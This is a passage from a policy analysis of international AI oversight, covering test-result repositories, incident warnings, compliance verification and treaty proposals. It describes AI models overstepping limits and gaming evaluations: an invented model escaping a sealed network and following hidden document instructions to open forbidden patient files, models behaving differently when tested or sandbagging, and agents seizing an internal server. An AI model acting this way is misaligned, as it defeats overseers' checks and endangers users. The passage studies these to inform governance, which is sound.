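Illinois requires audits under SB 315, the law that also contains its incident-reporting rules. A legal requirement is a firmer basis for a repository than a pledge, since a company cannot drop it when an audit becomes inconvenient. Other countries would benefit only if they could see the findings and how much access the auditor had, because their officials would learn very little from a statement that a company passed.

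### Joint tests by several countries

The network has published three joint testing exercises, which give some idea of how difficult it would be to share results. In the first, a pilot, the network (then called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes) tested one model on two software platforms, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. Members documented their methods so they could compare how differences in method affected the results. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the second, which examined how well models follow safety rules in different languages, according to *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025).

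The third exercise concerned agents. Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the part on cybersecurity. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) does not list the United States among the participants. In Singapore's part, testers ran two models as agents in nine languages. Two other models judged the agents' behaviour, and people then checked the records. The aim was to learn how to test agents, and the test results were secondary. The exercises are therefore good preparation for a repository, but they would contribute few of the findings that a hospital or a regulator wants to look up.

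The network's July guide is similarly limited to existing automated tests of what models can do. It leaves out adversarial tests of safeguards, tests of agents and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, though it says the network may address these later. A repository meant to warn people about jailbreaks and escaping agents would need all three. At their 2025 meeting, the network's members had not agreed on how flexible a report template should be.

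A country can take part in a joint test without being able to run one itself. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, examined the documented roles of all ten members and found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya moved from annotating data to designing tasks. In the third exercise its researchers built tests on fraud, phishing and impersonation and prepared data in Kiswahili, but there is no record that they ran a model. Adan and colleagues argue that an independent evaluator must also be able to run and repeat its tests, and to keep doing so over time.

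A government that can read a repository entry but lacks the computers or model access to repeat the test has to take the result on trust. Adan and colleagues want access to come with a say over what evaluators test, how they test it and what they publish. The repository could set aside computing time for members to rerun important tests, especially in languages the original testers did not use. Safeguards can work differently in another language, so a result from tests in English alone may not hold for a clinic in Mombasa.

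Richer countries can lose access too. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers. In September it wrote that, according to Anthropic, no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 model. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that in October the British minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan, confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He conceded that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed" about how long any arrangement will last. A repository that depends on such agreements could suddenly stop receiving results on the most important models.

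China does not belong to the network, but there is some interest there in sharing evidence. The World Internet Conference, in a report with leads in Beijing and Cambridge, asks countries to coordinate safety evaluations so that the evidence is comparable and open to review. Chinese institutes could contribute entries in the same format without joining the network, if the host accepted them.

### From a finding to a warning

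The Tarn example can be extended to show how an entry could lead to action abroad. After the December incident with the hospital's scheduling product in country C, the institute in country B tests version 2 of Tarn on 12 January. It finds that instructions hidden in a document can make the product's agent open files it has no permission to read. The attack works in 31 of 100 attempts.

The institute tells the developer the same day and gives it 24 hours to point out factual errors, but the developer cannot block the finding. The institute then enters the weakness in the restricted tier under A-0412, version 2. The repository alerts the authorities in participating countries. The authority in country C contacts the scheduling product's supplier, which knows its customers and passes the warning on to them. Each recipient gets a different part of the entry.

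| Recipient | What it receives |
|---|---|
| The developer and other institutes | The hidden instructions, the settings and records of all 100 attempts |
| The authority in country C | The affected version, the type of weakness, the success rate and suggested limits |
| The hospital | Advice not to let the agent open outside documents while it can reach patient files |
| The public | Nothing until the developer has repaired the weakness or 90 days have passed; then a summary |

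On 14 January the hospital stops the agent from opening outside documents. The agent can still book appointments, and staff read the referral letters themselves. The developer releases version 3 on 2 February, and the same attack works in 2 of 100 attempts. The warning for version 2 stays in place, and the entry for version 3 lists the remaining weakness. The hospital lets the agent read documents again but requires a person to approve each request for a patient file.

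Limiting one function is much less disruptive than switching off a whole model, as happened with Anthropic's models in June. A false alarm also does less harm, so authorities can warn people earlier. But the chain of warnings depends on accurate records of who uses what. If the supplier had not recorded which version its product runs on, the warning would have stopped there. A private warning also could not reach everyone if Tarn had open weights, because nobody has a list of the people who downloaded it. For open models, the institute would have to either say nothing or issue a public warning that attackers can also read.

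Software security has had a similar system since 1999, when the CVE programme began giving publicly known software flaws a common identifier so that companies using different security tools could tell they were talking about the same flaw. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, also keeps a list of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and federal civilian agencies must fix those by a set date. A shared audit repository could likewise distinguish weaknesses that testers have found from those that somebody has used. It could also be at risk if it depended on one government for funding. The CVE programme relies on the US government, and its contract nearly lapsed in April 2025 before CISA extended it.

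Model weaknesses are harder to catalogue than software flaws. A given version of a program usually either has a flaw or does not, and a repair normally removes it. A jailbreak works in some share of attempts, and the developer may only be able to reduce that share, as in the Tarn example. The AI Incident Database records real events, which a store of test results does not, but it often lacks the technical detail needed to connect them to a tested version. If both used the same identifiers, readers could see whether a known weakness had already caused harm.

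### What test results cannot show

A model may behave better in a test than in use. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) says some models can now distinguish between evaluation and deployment and change their behaviour accordingly. If Tarn stayed inside the practice network because it recognised the network as a test, the repository would contain a falsely reassuring result. Repeating the test would not help, because it would only give a more precise estimate of how Tarn behaves when tested.

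Giving auditors deeper access would partly solve this problem. At the second level of assurance, they would use information from inside the model to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. At the third, they would also monitor the model in use and could compare its behaviour with the test results. Brundage and colleagues do not expect even these audits to catch everything, and most testers today have less access than the audits would require. A poor result in the repository, such as an escape during a test, would therefore be more informative than a good one, because a model that did not escape may only have recognised the test.

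The second gap is that audits and evaluations cover models and companies, not what users do with the models. According to the January warning, someone could use hidden instructions to reach patient files through Tarn. Investigators need usage records to find out whether anyone has. The developer of a closed model can see the requests that reach its servers. The hospital has the agent's activity log and knows which files the agent was allowed to open. Neither record is enough alone, since the developer may not know that a file was off limits and the hospital may not see the hidden instructions.

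Records of real use are far more sensitive than test results. Anthropic found its three breaches by searching records of its own tests, which contained no customer conversations. A similar search of real use would cover medical questions, legal advice and business plans. A central store of such records would attract thieves, and governments could use it to watch their critics.

The repository could avoid holding usage records. The institute would describe the pattern to look for, and the developer and the hospital would search their own records and report the number of matches. An authority seeking a particular conversation would have to follow its country's usual legal procedure. This protects privacy better than pooling the records, but it relies on companies to search honestly, and they can only search the records they have kept. Keeping records longer would help investigators but would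 expose more people if somebody stole the data.

Even an accurate search would produce many false alarms, because misuse is rare. Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations a day, 10 of which are real attempts at the January attack. A filter that catches 9 of them but wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other conversations would produce about 10,000 false alarms. Passing every flagged conversation to an authority, let alone a foreign one, would expose about 1,100 innocent conversations for each attack found. The developer would have to narrow the list before sharing it, for example by checking which agents went on to open a patient file.

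None of this would reveal much about misuse of open-weight models, because criminals who run their own copies have no reason to keep logs. A hospital that runs its own copy can still search its logs.

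## How other states could check compliance

Registration, incident reporting and auditing all rely heavily on information from the developer. A foreign government that suspects a company of training a model without registering it, hiding an incident or filing a misleading audit would need different evidence in each case. A frontier training run occupies thousands of chips for months, so outsiders can look for it. The only evidence of an incident may be a few files on the developer's servers. Outsiders may be able to read an audit, but somebody has to compare it with the developer's internal records to find out whether it is misleading.

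No text from autumn 2026 gives a government the right to check compliance in another country. Scher provides the fullest list of methods, with 28 ways governments could police a ban on some AI research. Such a ban would be harder to police than a register, because inspectors would have to judge what researchers were working on as well as how much compute they used. Many of the methods would work for both a ban and a register, though Scher is uncertain how easy verification would be.

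### An unregistered training run

Tarn, the invented model from earlier sections, takes 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a run of 100 days (8.64 × 10⁶ seconds) needs about 87,000 chips:

3 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.64 × 10⁶) ≈ 87,000

With cooling, these chips would draw more than 100 megawatts. Few companies could buy, house and power so many, and few companies make them. Belfield notes that many steps in the chip supply chain involve only one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment on the nuclear exporters' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

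Chip records take advantage of this concentration. Under Belfield's plan, each advanced chip would get a unique number and an entry in a registry, and owners would later have to record every transfer. An authority could then count each company's chips. Cloud providers and data-centre operators would also report large jobs, and the authority would compare these reports with the register of models. If a provider reported that one customer had used 60,000 chips for four months, and the customer had registered nothing, the authority could question that customer.

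A cloud customer using many chips may not be training a model, since running a finished one for millions of users also takes many chips. A developer could also split a training run among providers in several countries, so that it would look suspicious only if governments combined the providers' reports. A developer that owned its data centre would have no outside provider to report it. Cloud companies already have much of the information because they bill customers for chip use, but no international agreement requires anyone to share it. The American reporting duties that Belfield wanted to build on came largely from the executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

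Inspectors could check the records on site by counting the chips, comparing them with the registry and looking for tampering, for example with a chip's location-reporting feature. They would then check whether the operator's usage reports fit what they had found. A visit can establish that the chips are where they should be, but not how they were used in earlier months.

Inspection is well established in other fields but untested as a way to enforce an AI agreement. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows short-notice inspections of any facility in a member state, and the state cannot refuse them, but Scher points out that no member has ever demanded one. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal secret intelligence, and it looks foolish if the inspectors find nothing. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches.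 This would protect companies from searches made without good grounds, but it might give a guilty company time to remove evidence.

Technical attestation would let auditors gather evidence from the chips. In a simple version that Belfield describes, an auditor sends a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips. If a chip answers late, it may be busy with an undeclared training run, though the auditor learns only whether the chip is in use.

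Random checks are much better at catching large violations than small ones. Suppose an operator reports 20,000 idle chips but secretly trains a model on 3,000 of them, enough to pass the EU's compute threshold in about 100 days. If the auditor challenges 20 chips at random, the chance of picking at least one of the 3,000 is 1 − 0.85²⁰, or about 96%. If the operator uses only eight chips, the chance is below 1%.

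A more ambitious version would show what a chip had run. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model weights in its memory. The developer would keep the code, data and settings from the training run and give them to an inspector, who would repeat a short stretch of the training and check that it produced the same fingerprint. Scher says chip-use checks like these still need significant research. Today's chips also use proprietary hardware and software, which makes it hard to prove which model a chip is running. In the meantime, software could use power draw and memory traffic to guess whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one, much as cloud companies already detect unauthorised cryptocurrency mining.

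These checks cover only the chips that inspectors know about. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. Intelligence agencies could look for them through intercepted communications, payments, hiring and informants. Arms control treaties since the 1970s have let states monitor each other with "national technical means", such as satellites, and forbidden them to interfere with this monitoring. But a government that learned of a site from a secret source might be unable to show others its evidence.

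### Research that needs few chips

Algorithmic research is much harder to detect than a frontier training run. As noted earlier, about half of the innovations behind two leading models needed less computing capacity than eight H100s provide. At the speed assumed above, eight H100s perform 10²¹ operations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size.

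No register would forbid research into better algorithms, but a better algorithm could let a developer train a dangerous model with too little compute to trigger a filing. Authorities could test released models for sudden improvements that the declared compute doesn't explain. Scher warns that such results can only justify further questions, because nobody can predict well how much a given amount of compute or data will improve a model.

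People are easier to find than small computing clusters. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the frontier, so an authority could interview some of them. This advantage would shrink if AI systems took over most of the research, because these systems are easy to copy and small ones can run on ordinary hardware.

### A hidden incident

Chip records would have looked normal during the Hugging Face breach, because it came out of a planned test on OpenAI's own systems. When agents took over one of OpenAI's internal servers earlier that month, no outsider had logs to examine. An honest developer can also miss an incident, as Anthropic did.

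A foreign government would depend mostly on victims and people inside the company. Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find secret projects, and whistleblowers could also expose a hidden incident. An employee would contact an authority through a secure channel, anonymously if necessary. The authority would ask for details it could check, such as a date, a model's identifier or the name of a log file. It would compare these with registrations and victims' records, then ask the developer for documents without revealing that an employee had come forward.

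Governments could set up channels for whistleblowers now. Scher suggests modelling them on the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which protects people who report fraud and gives them 10–30% of the money it collects as a result. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For AI, he also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. But a tip can be mistaken or malicious, and if only a few people knew about an incident, their employer may easily guess who reported it. A government also can't tell from a lack of tips whether anyone is breaking the rules.

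Whistleblower protections often don't cover reports to foreign governments. California's SB 53 protects some employees who report serious dangers to the state's attorney general or to federal authorities, but not those who report them to another country. An engineer in San Francisco who warned Norway about an intrusion there might have to rely on whatever protection other laws offered.

OpenAI fired three employees in the autumn, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe the company fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this. Balesni said former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. If employees are this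 afraid of contact with evaluators OpenAI was about to invite in, they would probably be even less willing to contact a foreign government.

Scher's list includes two cheaper measures that could be adapted to incidents. Developers could keep records for later inspection that nobody can alter unnoticed. Five or more employees from different divisions could also regularly sign a statement that they know of no unreported incident. American executives already certify their companies' accounts and can go to prison for lying. These incident statements would make it riskier to hide an incident, but Scher doubts that they would stop a skilled and determined violator.

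A court may be able to obtain more information than any of these channels can. In November, California sued OpenAI. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleged that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Some of the 80 may already be public, and no court has ruled on the claim. But if the case goes ahead, the state could demand internal documents, and other governments could use whatever the court makes public.

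### A misleading audit

An accurate audit can still mislead if it covers only a developer's safest models or a period when nothing went wrong. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, calls for embedded evaluators in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). These are outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's.

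Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that embedded evaluators organise their work around the developer's own safety claims, which they would try to verify or disprove. Suppose Tarn's developer claims that it monitors every agent it uses internally. The evaluators could use the system that assigns chips to list all the agents that ran in September, then compare the list with the monitoring logs. If 12 of 400 agents are missing from the logs, the claim is false. The evaluators could then ask the engineers why those agents were missing and publish the result.

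Nuclear power plants face stricter outside inspection than AI developers do. Scher notes that the US nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every American plant since 1978. These inspectors work for the regulator, whereas AI developers choose their own evaluators and negotiate the terms of the evaluation.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) gives some idea of what insiders' access can reveal. The researchers read a private version of Anthropic's report and other internal data. They agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed one of its early-warning thresholds. An outsider with only the public version would have found it much harder to reach that view.

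The other publication, on how fast AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, is also relevant to registration. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR described three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October. A foreign authority could have compared that list with its register, although METR knew the models only by codename.

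### Whether the companies have kept their pledges

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators employee-like access so they could check safety practices and report misbehaviour by the company's models. OpenAI's Sam Altman pledged to do the same. By the end of November both companies had signed up evaluators, but on quite different terms.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive this access. The team has six members, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. OpenAI followed in November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The table compares three of the arrangements.

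| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | – | Four months | Six weeks, from early December |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk teams | Agreed claims, models and periods | A few models, selected tests and safety documents |
| Talking to employees | As with a colleague, except on listed subjects | Employees OpenAI has approved; for others, Apollo must involve OpenAI first | – |
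| Publication | No veto; Anthropic can redact set categories | OpenAI can redact confidential information | OpenAI can redact non-public information; no results on internal-only models |

A dash means the published accounts do not specify the point.

Anthropic has carried out its pledge for at least one team, METR. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can also state publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need its approval to publish. Anthropic also uses the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator, but it pays Accenture for the work and the two companies run a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that a group of evaluators had published an open letter opposing such commercial ties.

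OpenAI has only partly kept its pledge. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), one outside researcher complained that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that no standards for this work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but concludes that the terms fall short of what Altman promised.

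One of Apollo's conditions is that it can publish what an employee tells it about an incident only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can at least say so. This protects the company against rumours, but it could matter a great deal for hidden incidents because it also lets the company delay or weaken the disclosures that would embarrass it most.

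None of the evaluators named so far comes from a government, so other states will mostly have to rely on what the evaluators publish. A government that wanted more information could ask for its AI safety institute to join the team.

### Where good evidence is still missing

The next table summarizes the methods. "Good" means a method could give strong evidence if governments or companies fully adopted it. None has yet done so across borders.

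| Violation | Chip and cloud records | Inspection | Attestation | Embedded evaluators | Whistleblowers | Good evidence available yet? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregistered large run, known data centre | Good | Some | Good, once it works | Good | Some | Yes, if providers must report |
| Unregistered run, secret data centre | Little | Only once someone finds the site | None | Little | Some | **No** |
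| Algorithmic research on a few chips | None | Little | Little | Some | Some | **No** |
| Hidden incident | None | Little | Little | Some, with full access to logs | Some | **No** |
| Misleading audit | Only for claims about compute | Only for claims about physical security | Only for claims about training | Good | Some | Partly, where evaluators have deep access |
| Maturity of the method | Data exist; no duty to share them | Established elsewhere, untried for AI agreements | Research stage | Voluntary pilots | Ready to set up | |

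### How much inspectors should see

Developers have good reasons to limit what inspectors see. Inspectors could leak secrets, as could officials with access to confidential filings, and a security hole in the monitoring system could expose many companies at once. Scher also warns that governments could abuse some methods for surveillance or political repression. For example, software that watches every researcher's computer could help officials find critics.

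Several proposals would let inspectors check compliance without seeing the underlying material. Belfield's chip challenge reveals nothing about the content of a calculation, and he proposes anonymising the detailed usage reports that auditors would receive. Scher describes AI software that would read a company's code and report only whether it contained forbidden research. Inspectors would still have to make sure that the company had submitted all of its code and that nobody had tricked the software.

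Such narrow checks suit investigations of unregistered training runs, where the authority first needs to know whether a large undeclared run took place. They are much less suitable for audits, because deciding whether a model's capabilities have crossed a danger threshold takes judgement, and readers can't assess that judgement without seeing the evidence.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up, which would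 increase the risks METR was worried about. His argument is plausible, but Anthropic also benefits from the secrecy.

McCandlish described that assessment as separate from the embedded-evaluator pledge. The assessment's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, but the embedded team has to accept redactions only in narrow categories agreed in advance. Future reports could therefore contain more evidence, depending on how broadly Anthropic interprets those categories.

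Governments could also ask for a confidential version of the audit findings. Transluce will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. A national authority could receive the same findings, or officials from several countries could read them on the company's premises without taking copies. More people would know the secrets, but a foreign government would no longer have to rely on a summary redacted by the developer.

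## Obstacles to making the measures binding

A foreign government that catches a developer hiding a training run or an incident can do little unless a rule required the developer to report it. The international texts of autumn 2026 created no such rule. To create one, governments could sign a treaty, pass matching national laws, or attach conditions to access to customers, public contracts or chips.

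| Route | What it needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty with an agency | Agreed definitions, ratification, an agency with staff and rights of access | No hold on a state that stays out |
| Matching national laws | Similar triggers, deadlines and fines, and permission to share filings abroad | Developers can move work to the country with the weakest law |
| Market access | A law that bars unregistered models from a market developers want to keep | Users lose the model if the developer leaves |
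| Public purchasing | A clause in government contracts | Little effect on developers with few public customers |
| Chip supply | Export rules in the few countries that make advanced chips or the machines for them | Smuggling; no hold on the suppliers themselves |

Governments can combine these routes. The EU AI Act also sets a condition on market access, since it applies to any developer that offers a model in the EU, wherever it trained the model.

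Countries can adopt matching laws without a treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, cannot compel its members to do anything, but many of them write its recommendations into their own banking rules. Its members include the United States and China. In September 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, suggested a similar board for AI, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*.

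Public purchasing is probably the quickest way to make these measures binding. A health ministry could buy only products whose underlying model is registered, and require the supplier to report incidents within 72 hours. If the supplier hid an incident, the ministry could cancel the contract and claim damages without a new regulator. But a clause limited to the purchased product would not cover incidents like those of 2026, which happened in developers' own tests.

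Refusing market access is a stronger threat, but carrying it out would hurt a country that depends on foreign models. The American order in June that led Anthropic to switch off two models showed how quickly access can end. Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* reports that leaders at that month's summit discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to give other countries or companies access to advanced American models. A government hoping to join such a scheme may hesitate to impose conditions on the developers of those models.

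### Treaty and agency proposals

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty. It would restrict developers only above a compute threshold, where they would need audits of their models, information security and governance. A network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable.

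The paper also reviews earlier proposals, which differ widely on where oversight should begin. Several would add a level above which only a joint international laboratory could build models, and some would ban the largest models.

| Proposal | Regulation begins | Joint laboratory only | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil, in two papers | 10²¹ FLOP | Above 10²⁴ | – |
| Bilge | 10²³ FLOP | Above 10²³ | Above 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
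| Trager and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | – | – |
| PauseAI, a campaign group | 10²⁵ FLOP | – | – |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues | – | Above "tolerable" risk | Above "unacceptable" risk, until adequate safeguards exist |

A dash means that the review gives no figure or no such level. At the lowest of these thresholds, inspectors would have to watch clusters as small as eight H100 chips. Tarn, the invented model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would exceed the limit in Bilge's ban by a factor of twelve. A treaty with that limit would forbid much of what frontier developers already do, so it is much harder to agree to than a duty to register.

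The power to pause depends on evidence that testers often cannot provide. The UK's AI Security Institute wrote in 2024 that evaluations could not certify a system as safe, according to Scholefield and colleagues, who also describe a dispute over the burden of proof. Luca Righetti assumes that governments must show a model is dangerous, so he wants tests convincing enough to justify a pause, such as a controlled trial of whether non-experts could make a biological weapon with a model's help. Miotti and Wasil would require the developer to provide "affirmative evidence of safety".

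The outcome of many cases would depend on who bears the burden of proof. Tarn, for example, escaped from a sealed network in 4 of 50 runs with its safeguards off. If the institutes had to prove danger, the developer could reply that customers never get the model without safeguards. If the developer had to prove safety, it would need to show that nobody could remove the safeguards. It might not be able to show this with today's tests, so requiring proof of safety could turn a conditional pause into a near-permanent one.

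Belfield proposes four institutions and relies more on controlling access to chips than on a power to stop individual models. Each country would first regulate training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. An International AI Agency would then monitor and harmonise the national rules, and promote research and the sharing of benefits, as the IAEA does for nuclear energy. A Secure Chips Agreement would let only countries with a certified regime import advanced chips. Finally, the United States and its allies could train frontier models in a joint public-private project.

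Suppose country D wants to import 50,000 advanced chips. It passes a law requiring developers to give notice of large training runs, protect the model weights and share test results. The agency checks that officials enforce the law, then certifies the country, and the chips can be delivered. If D later tolerates secret training runs, it loses its certification and further deliveries stop. D's own government can halt an undeclared run, penalise the laboratory or data centre responsible, and refuse to let the company accumulate large numbers of chips.

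This gives governments a reason to join and penalizes cheating, which the autumn declarations do not. But chips already delivered keep working, and some chips get past export rules. On 3 December a US Senate committee questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about how the company's advanced chips had reached China despite American controls, according to Boursorama's *Le Congrès se saisit du contrôle de Nvidia*. The agreement would also have least power over the United States, whose companies design most of these chips. Belfield himself expected the institutions to take years or decades.

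### France's attempt at a G7 group

The clearest test of what governments would accept took place in the G7, which France chaired in 2026. The group had recently been moving away from AI safety. Its 2025 statement on AI and prosperity did not contain the word "safety", as Kraus (2025) points out in *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*.

In late May 2026, French officials said the United States was unwilling to discuss regulating "industry players" (Herrero, 2026, *US refuses to budge on environmental impact of tech, regulating Big Tech*). Two days later, the G7 ministers' declaration acknowledged "certain risks" from AI and promised to address them in a way that favoured innovation. France's digital minister, Anne Le Hénanff, saw it as progress that the United States had accepted the need to discuss AI safety, which it had not done at the start (Boursorama, *Protection des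 mineurs, IA et impact énergétique*). The ministers also agreed to keep working towards a mutual understanding of how to assess AI risks (Department for Science, Innovation & Technology, *G7 nations agree first-ever joint approach to protecting children online*).

The leaders' summit in June also drew proposals from companies. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic and Google DeepMind CEOs push for US-led global AI coalition*, citing CNBC, reports that the two chief executives proposed a US-led coalition to set rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wanted it to include chip trade rules that excluded China. KSAT's *French president urges US to share cutting-edge AI* (2026) reports that Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, described the consensus as "we need something".

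At two ministerial meetings, in September and October, France's Le Hénanff asked the other G7 governments to commit to a high-level group that would test advanced models and share information on risks and incidents, according to UA.News' *US did not support France's initiative on advanced AI safety*, which summarises a Politico Europe report. On 22 September, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he had spoken to G7 colleagues about a Canadian idea, a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release.

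The October meeting, held online on the 20th, ended with a statement by the French chair alone. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) describes the statement from the Japanese government's translation. The ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before release. The statement called for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents, and mentioned a dedicated high-level group only as one of several options.

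Le Hénanff explained the outcome to French senators in a hearing that Public Sénat's *Sécurité, emploi* (2026) dates to 4 November. According to UA.News, she said Washington wanted to follow its own approach, was not ready to join a statement with the other six countries, and had asked them to wait for the results of its own assessment.

An anonymous White House official told Politico that the French proposal was a vaguely defined framework and that the administration was worried about unnecessary bureaucracy. The official pointed instead to President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, which was meant to bring government and industry together to speed up innovation and deploy models safely. Five days after the hearing, the Élysée published the Paris Call without the US government's signature.

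France plans to resume the G7 talks in December. It has little time, because the United States takes over the presidency in 2027 and can then set the agenda. The other six members could form the group without the United States, but they would be testing mostly American models and would depend on the developers or the US government for access.

France had asked for cooperation between governments, not new legal duties for developers, so the American refusal is a bad sign for a treaty that would include such duties. However, the United States has agreed to an incident channel with China and, as German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* notes, has stayed in the international network of AI testing bodies. It seems to prefer arrangements that commit it to little and that it can leave easily.

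### The case for using existing bodies and laws

The White House had a point about bureaucracy. The French statement lists four G7 channels that already deal with part of the subject: one for digital officials, one for cybersecurity agencies, one for the cyber experts of finance ministries and central banks, and one in the foreign-policy track. A fifth group might coordinate them, as France intended, or it might only add another meeting for the same few experts. American cybersecurity law has dozens of overlapping reporting requirements, which shows how easily new duties pile up.

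Existing voluntary work can also produce comparable information without a new institution. Under the G7's Hiroshima process, developers answer the same questions about how they follow its code of conduct. Nineteen organisations published answers in April 2025 and 31 in October 2026. Adding questions about incidents would be easier than founding an agency, and governments would not have to argue about who would run that agency.

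The argument that existing law is enough is even stronger in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, considers the AI Act sufficient to address risks from rogue AI. The AI Office has only been able to enforce the Act's duties on developers since August 2026, so a government could reasonably want to see how it uses its powers before negotiating anything else. General laws on hacking, negligence and product safety also apply to AI companies, and courts are used to enforcing them.

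Supporters of new rules reply that the 2026 incidents exposed gaps in these laws. The Hugging Face breach fell below California's threshold, and people disagree about whether the AI Act covers tests before release. European law gave the Australian government no right to be told about the intrusion into its Medicare portal.

Domestic legislation alone could close some of these gaps. California could lower its threshold, and Australia could pass a reporting law that applied to foreign developers. But a single legislature can't easily make another country's authority share a report or admit inspectors. The case for new international arrangements is therefore strongest for exchange and verification, and weakest for the basic duty to report.

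Not all European governments share Virkkunen's view. At a meeting in Brussels on 1 December, Hungary's technology minister said the EU should start work on an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. At the same meeting, Virkkunen talked about closer coordination between governments and industry on cybersecurity. In September she told Axios (2026) that the EU was working on a "blueprint" and discussing it with G7 partners, so she too sees some use in international work. EU leaders will discuss AI again on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*.

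### The United States and China

A treaty binds only the states that join it, and the United States and China have stayed out of even the voluntary declarations. The US government prefers voluntary reviews of models, and Trump has described the calls for regulation as the product of a conspiracy, according to Narcity. Even a president who wanted a treaty would need two-thirds of the Senate to vote for it.

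China accepts binding rules at home, including an algorithm registry, but abroad it has promoted its own institution, a World AI Cooperation Organization, which Premier Li Qiang proposed in Shanghai in July 2025. Rival powers are each likely to distrust a body built around the other. Amodei's coalition would exclude China from the chip trade, and Macron said in June that democracies wanted to keep advanced AI away from authoritarian governments, KSAT reports. China has no obvious reason to let inspectors from such a coalition into its laboratories.

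Other states can still regulate American and Chinese developers that sell in their markets. OpenAI and Anthropic reported their incidents to the EU although the United States had signed nothing. American policy may also change. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and at the hearing on Nvidia, Republicans joined them in attacking one of Trump's allies. Congress could then pass a federal law requiring reporting, but Trump could veto the bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds vote in both houses.

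### Competition and the life of a pledge

A company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that does not. Governments likewise worry that slowing down alone would leave them behind other countries. At the December meeting where ministers called for an agreement, Germany's digital minister said Europe needed to catch up with the leading developers. The EU is mobilising about €30 billion for seven AI "gigafactories". A rule that seemed to hold Europe back would face opposition even within governments that want an agreement.

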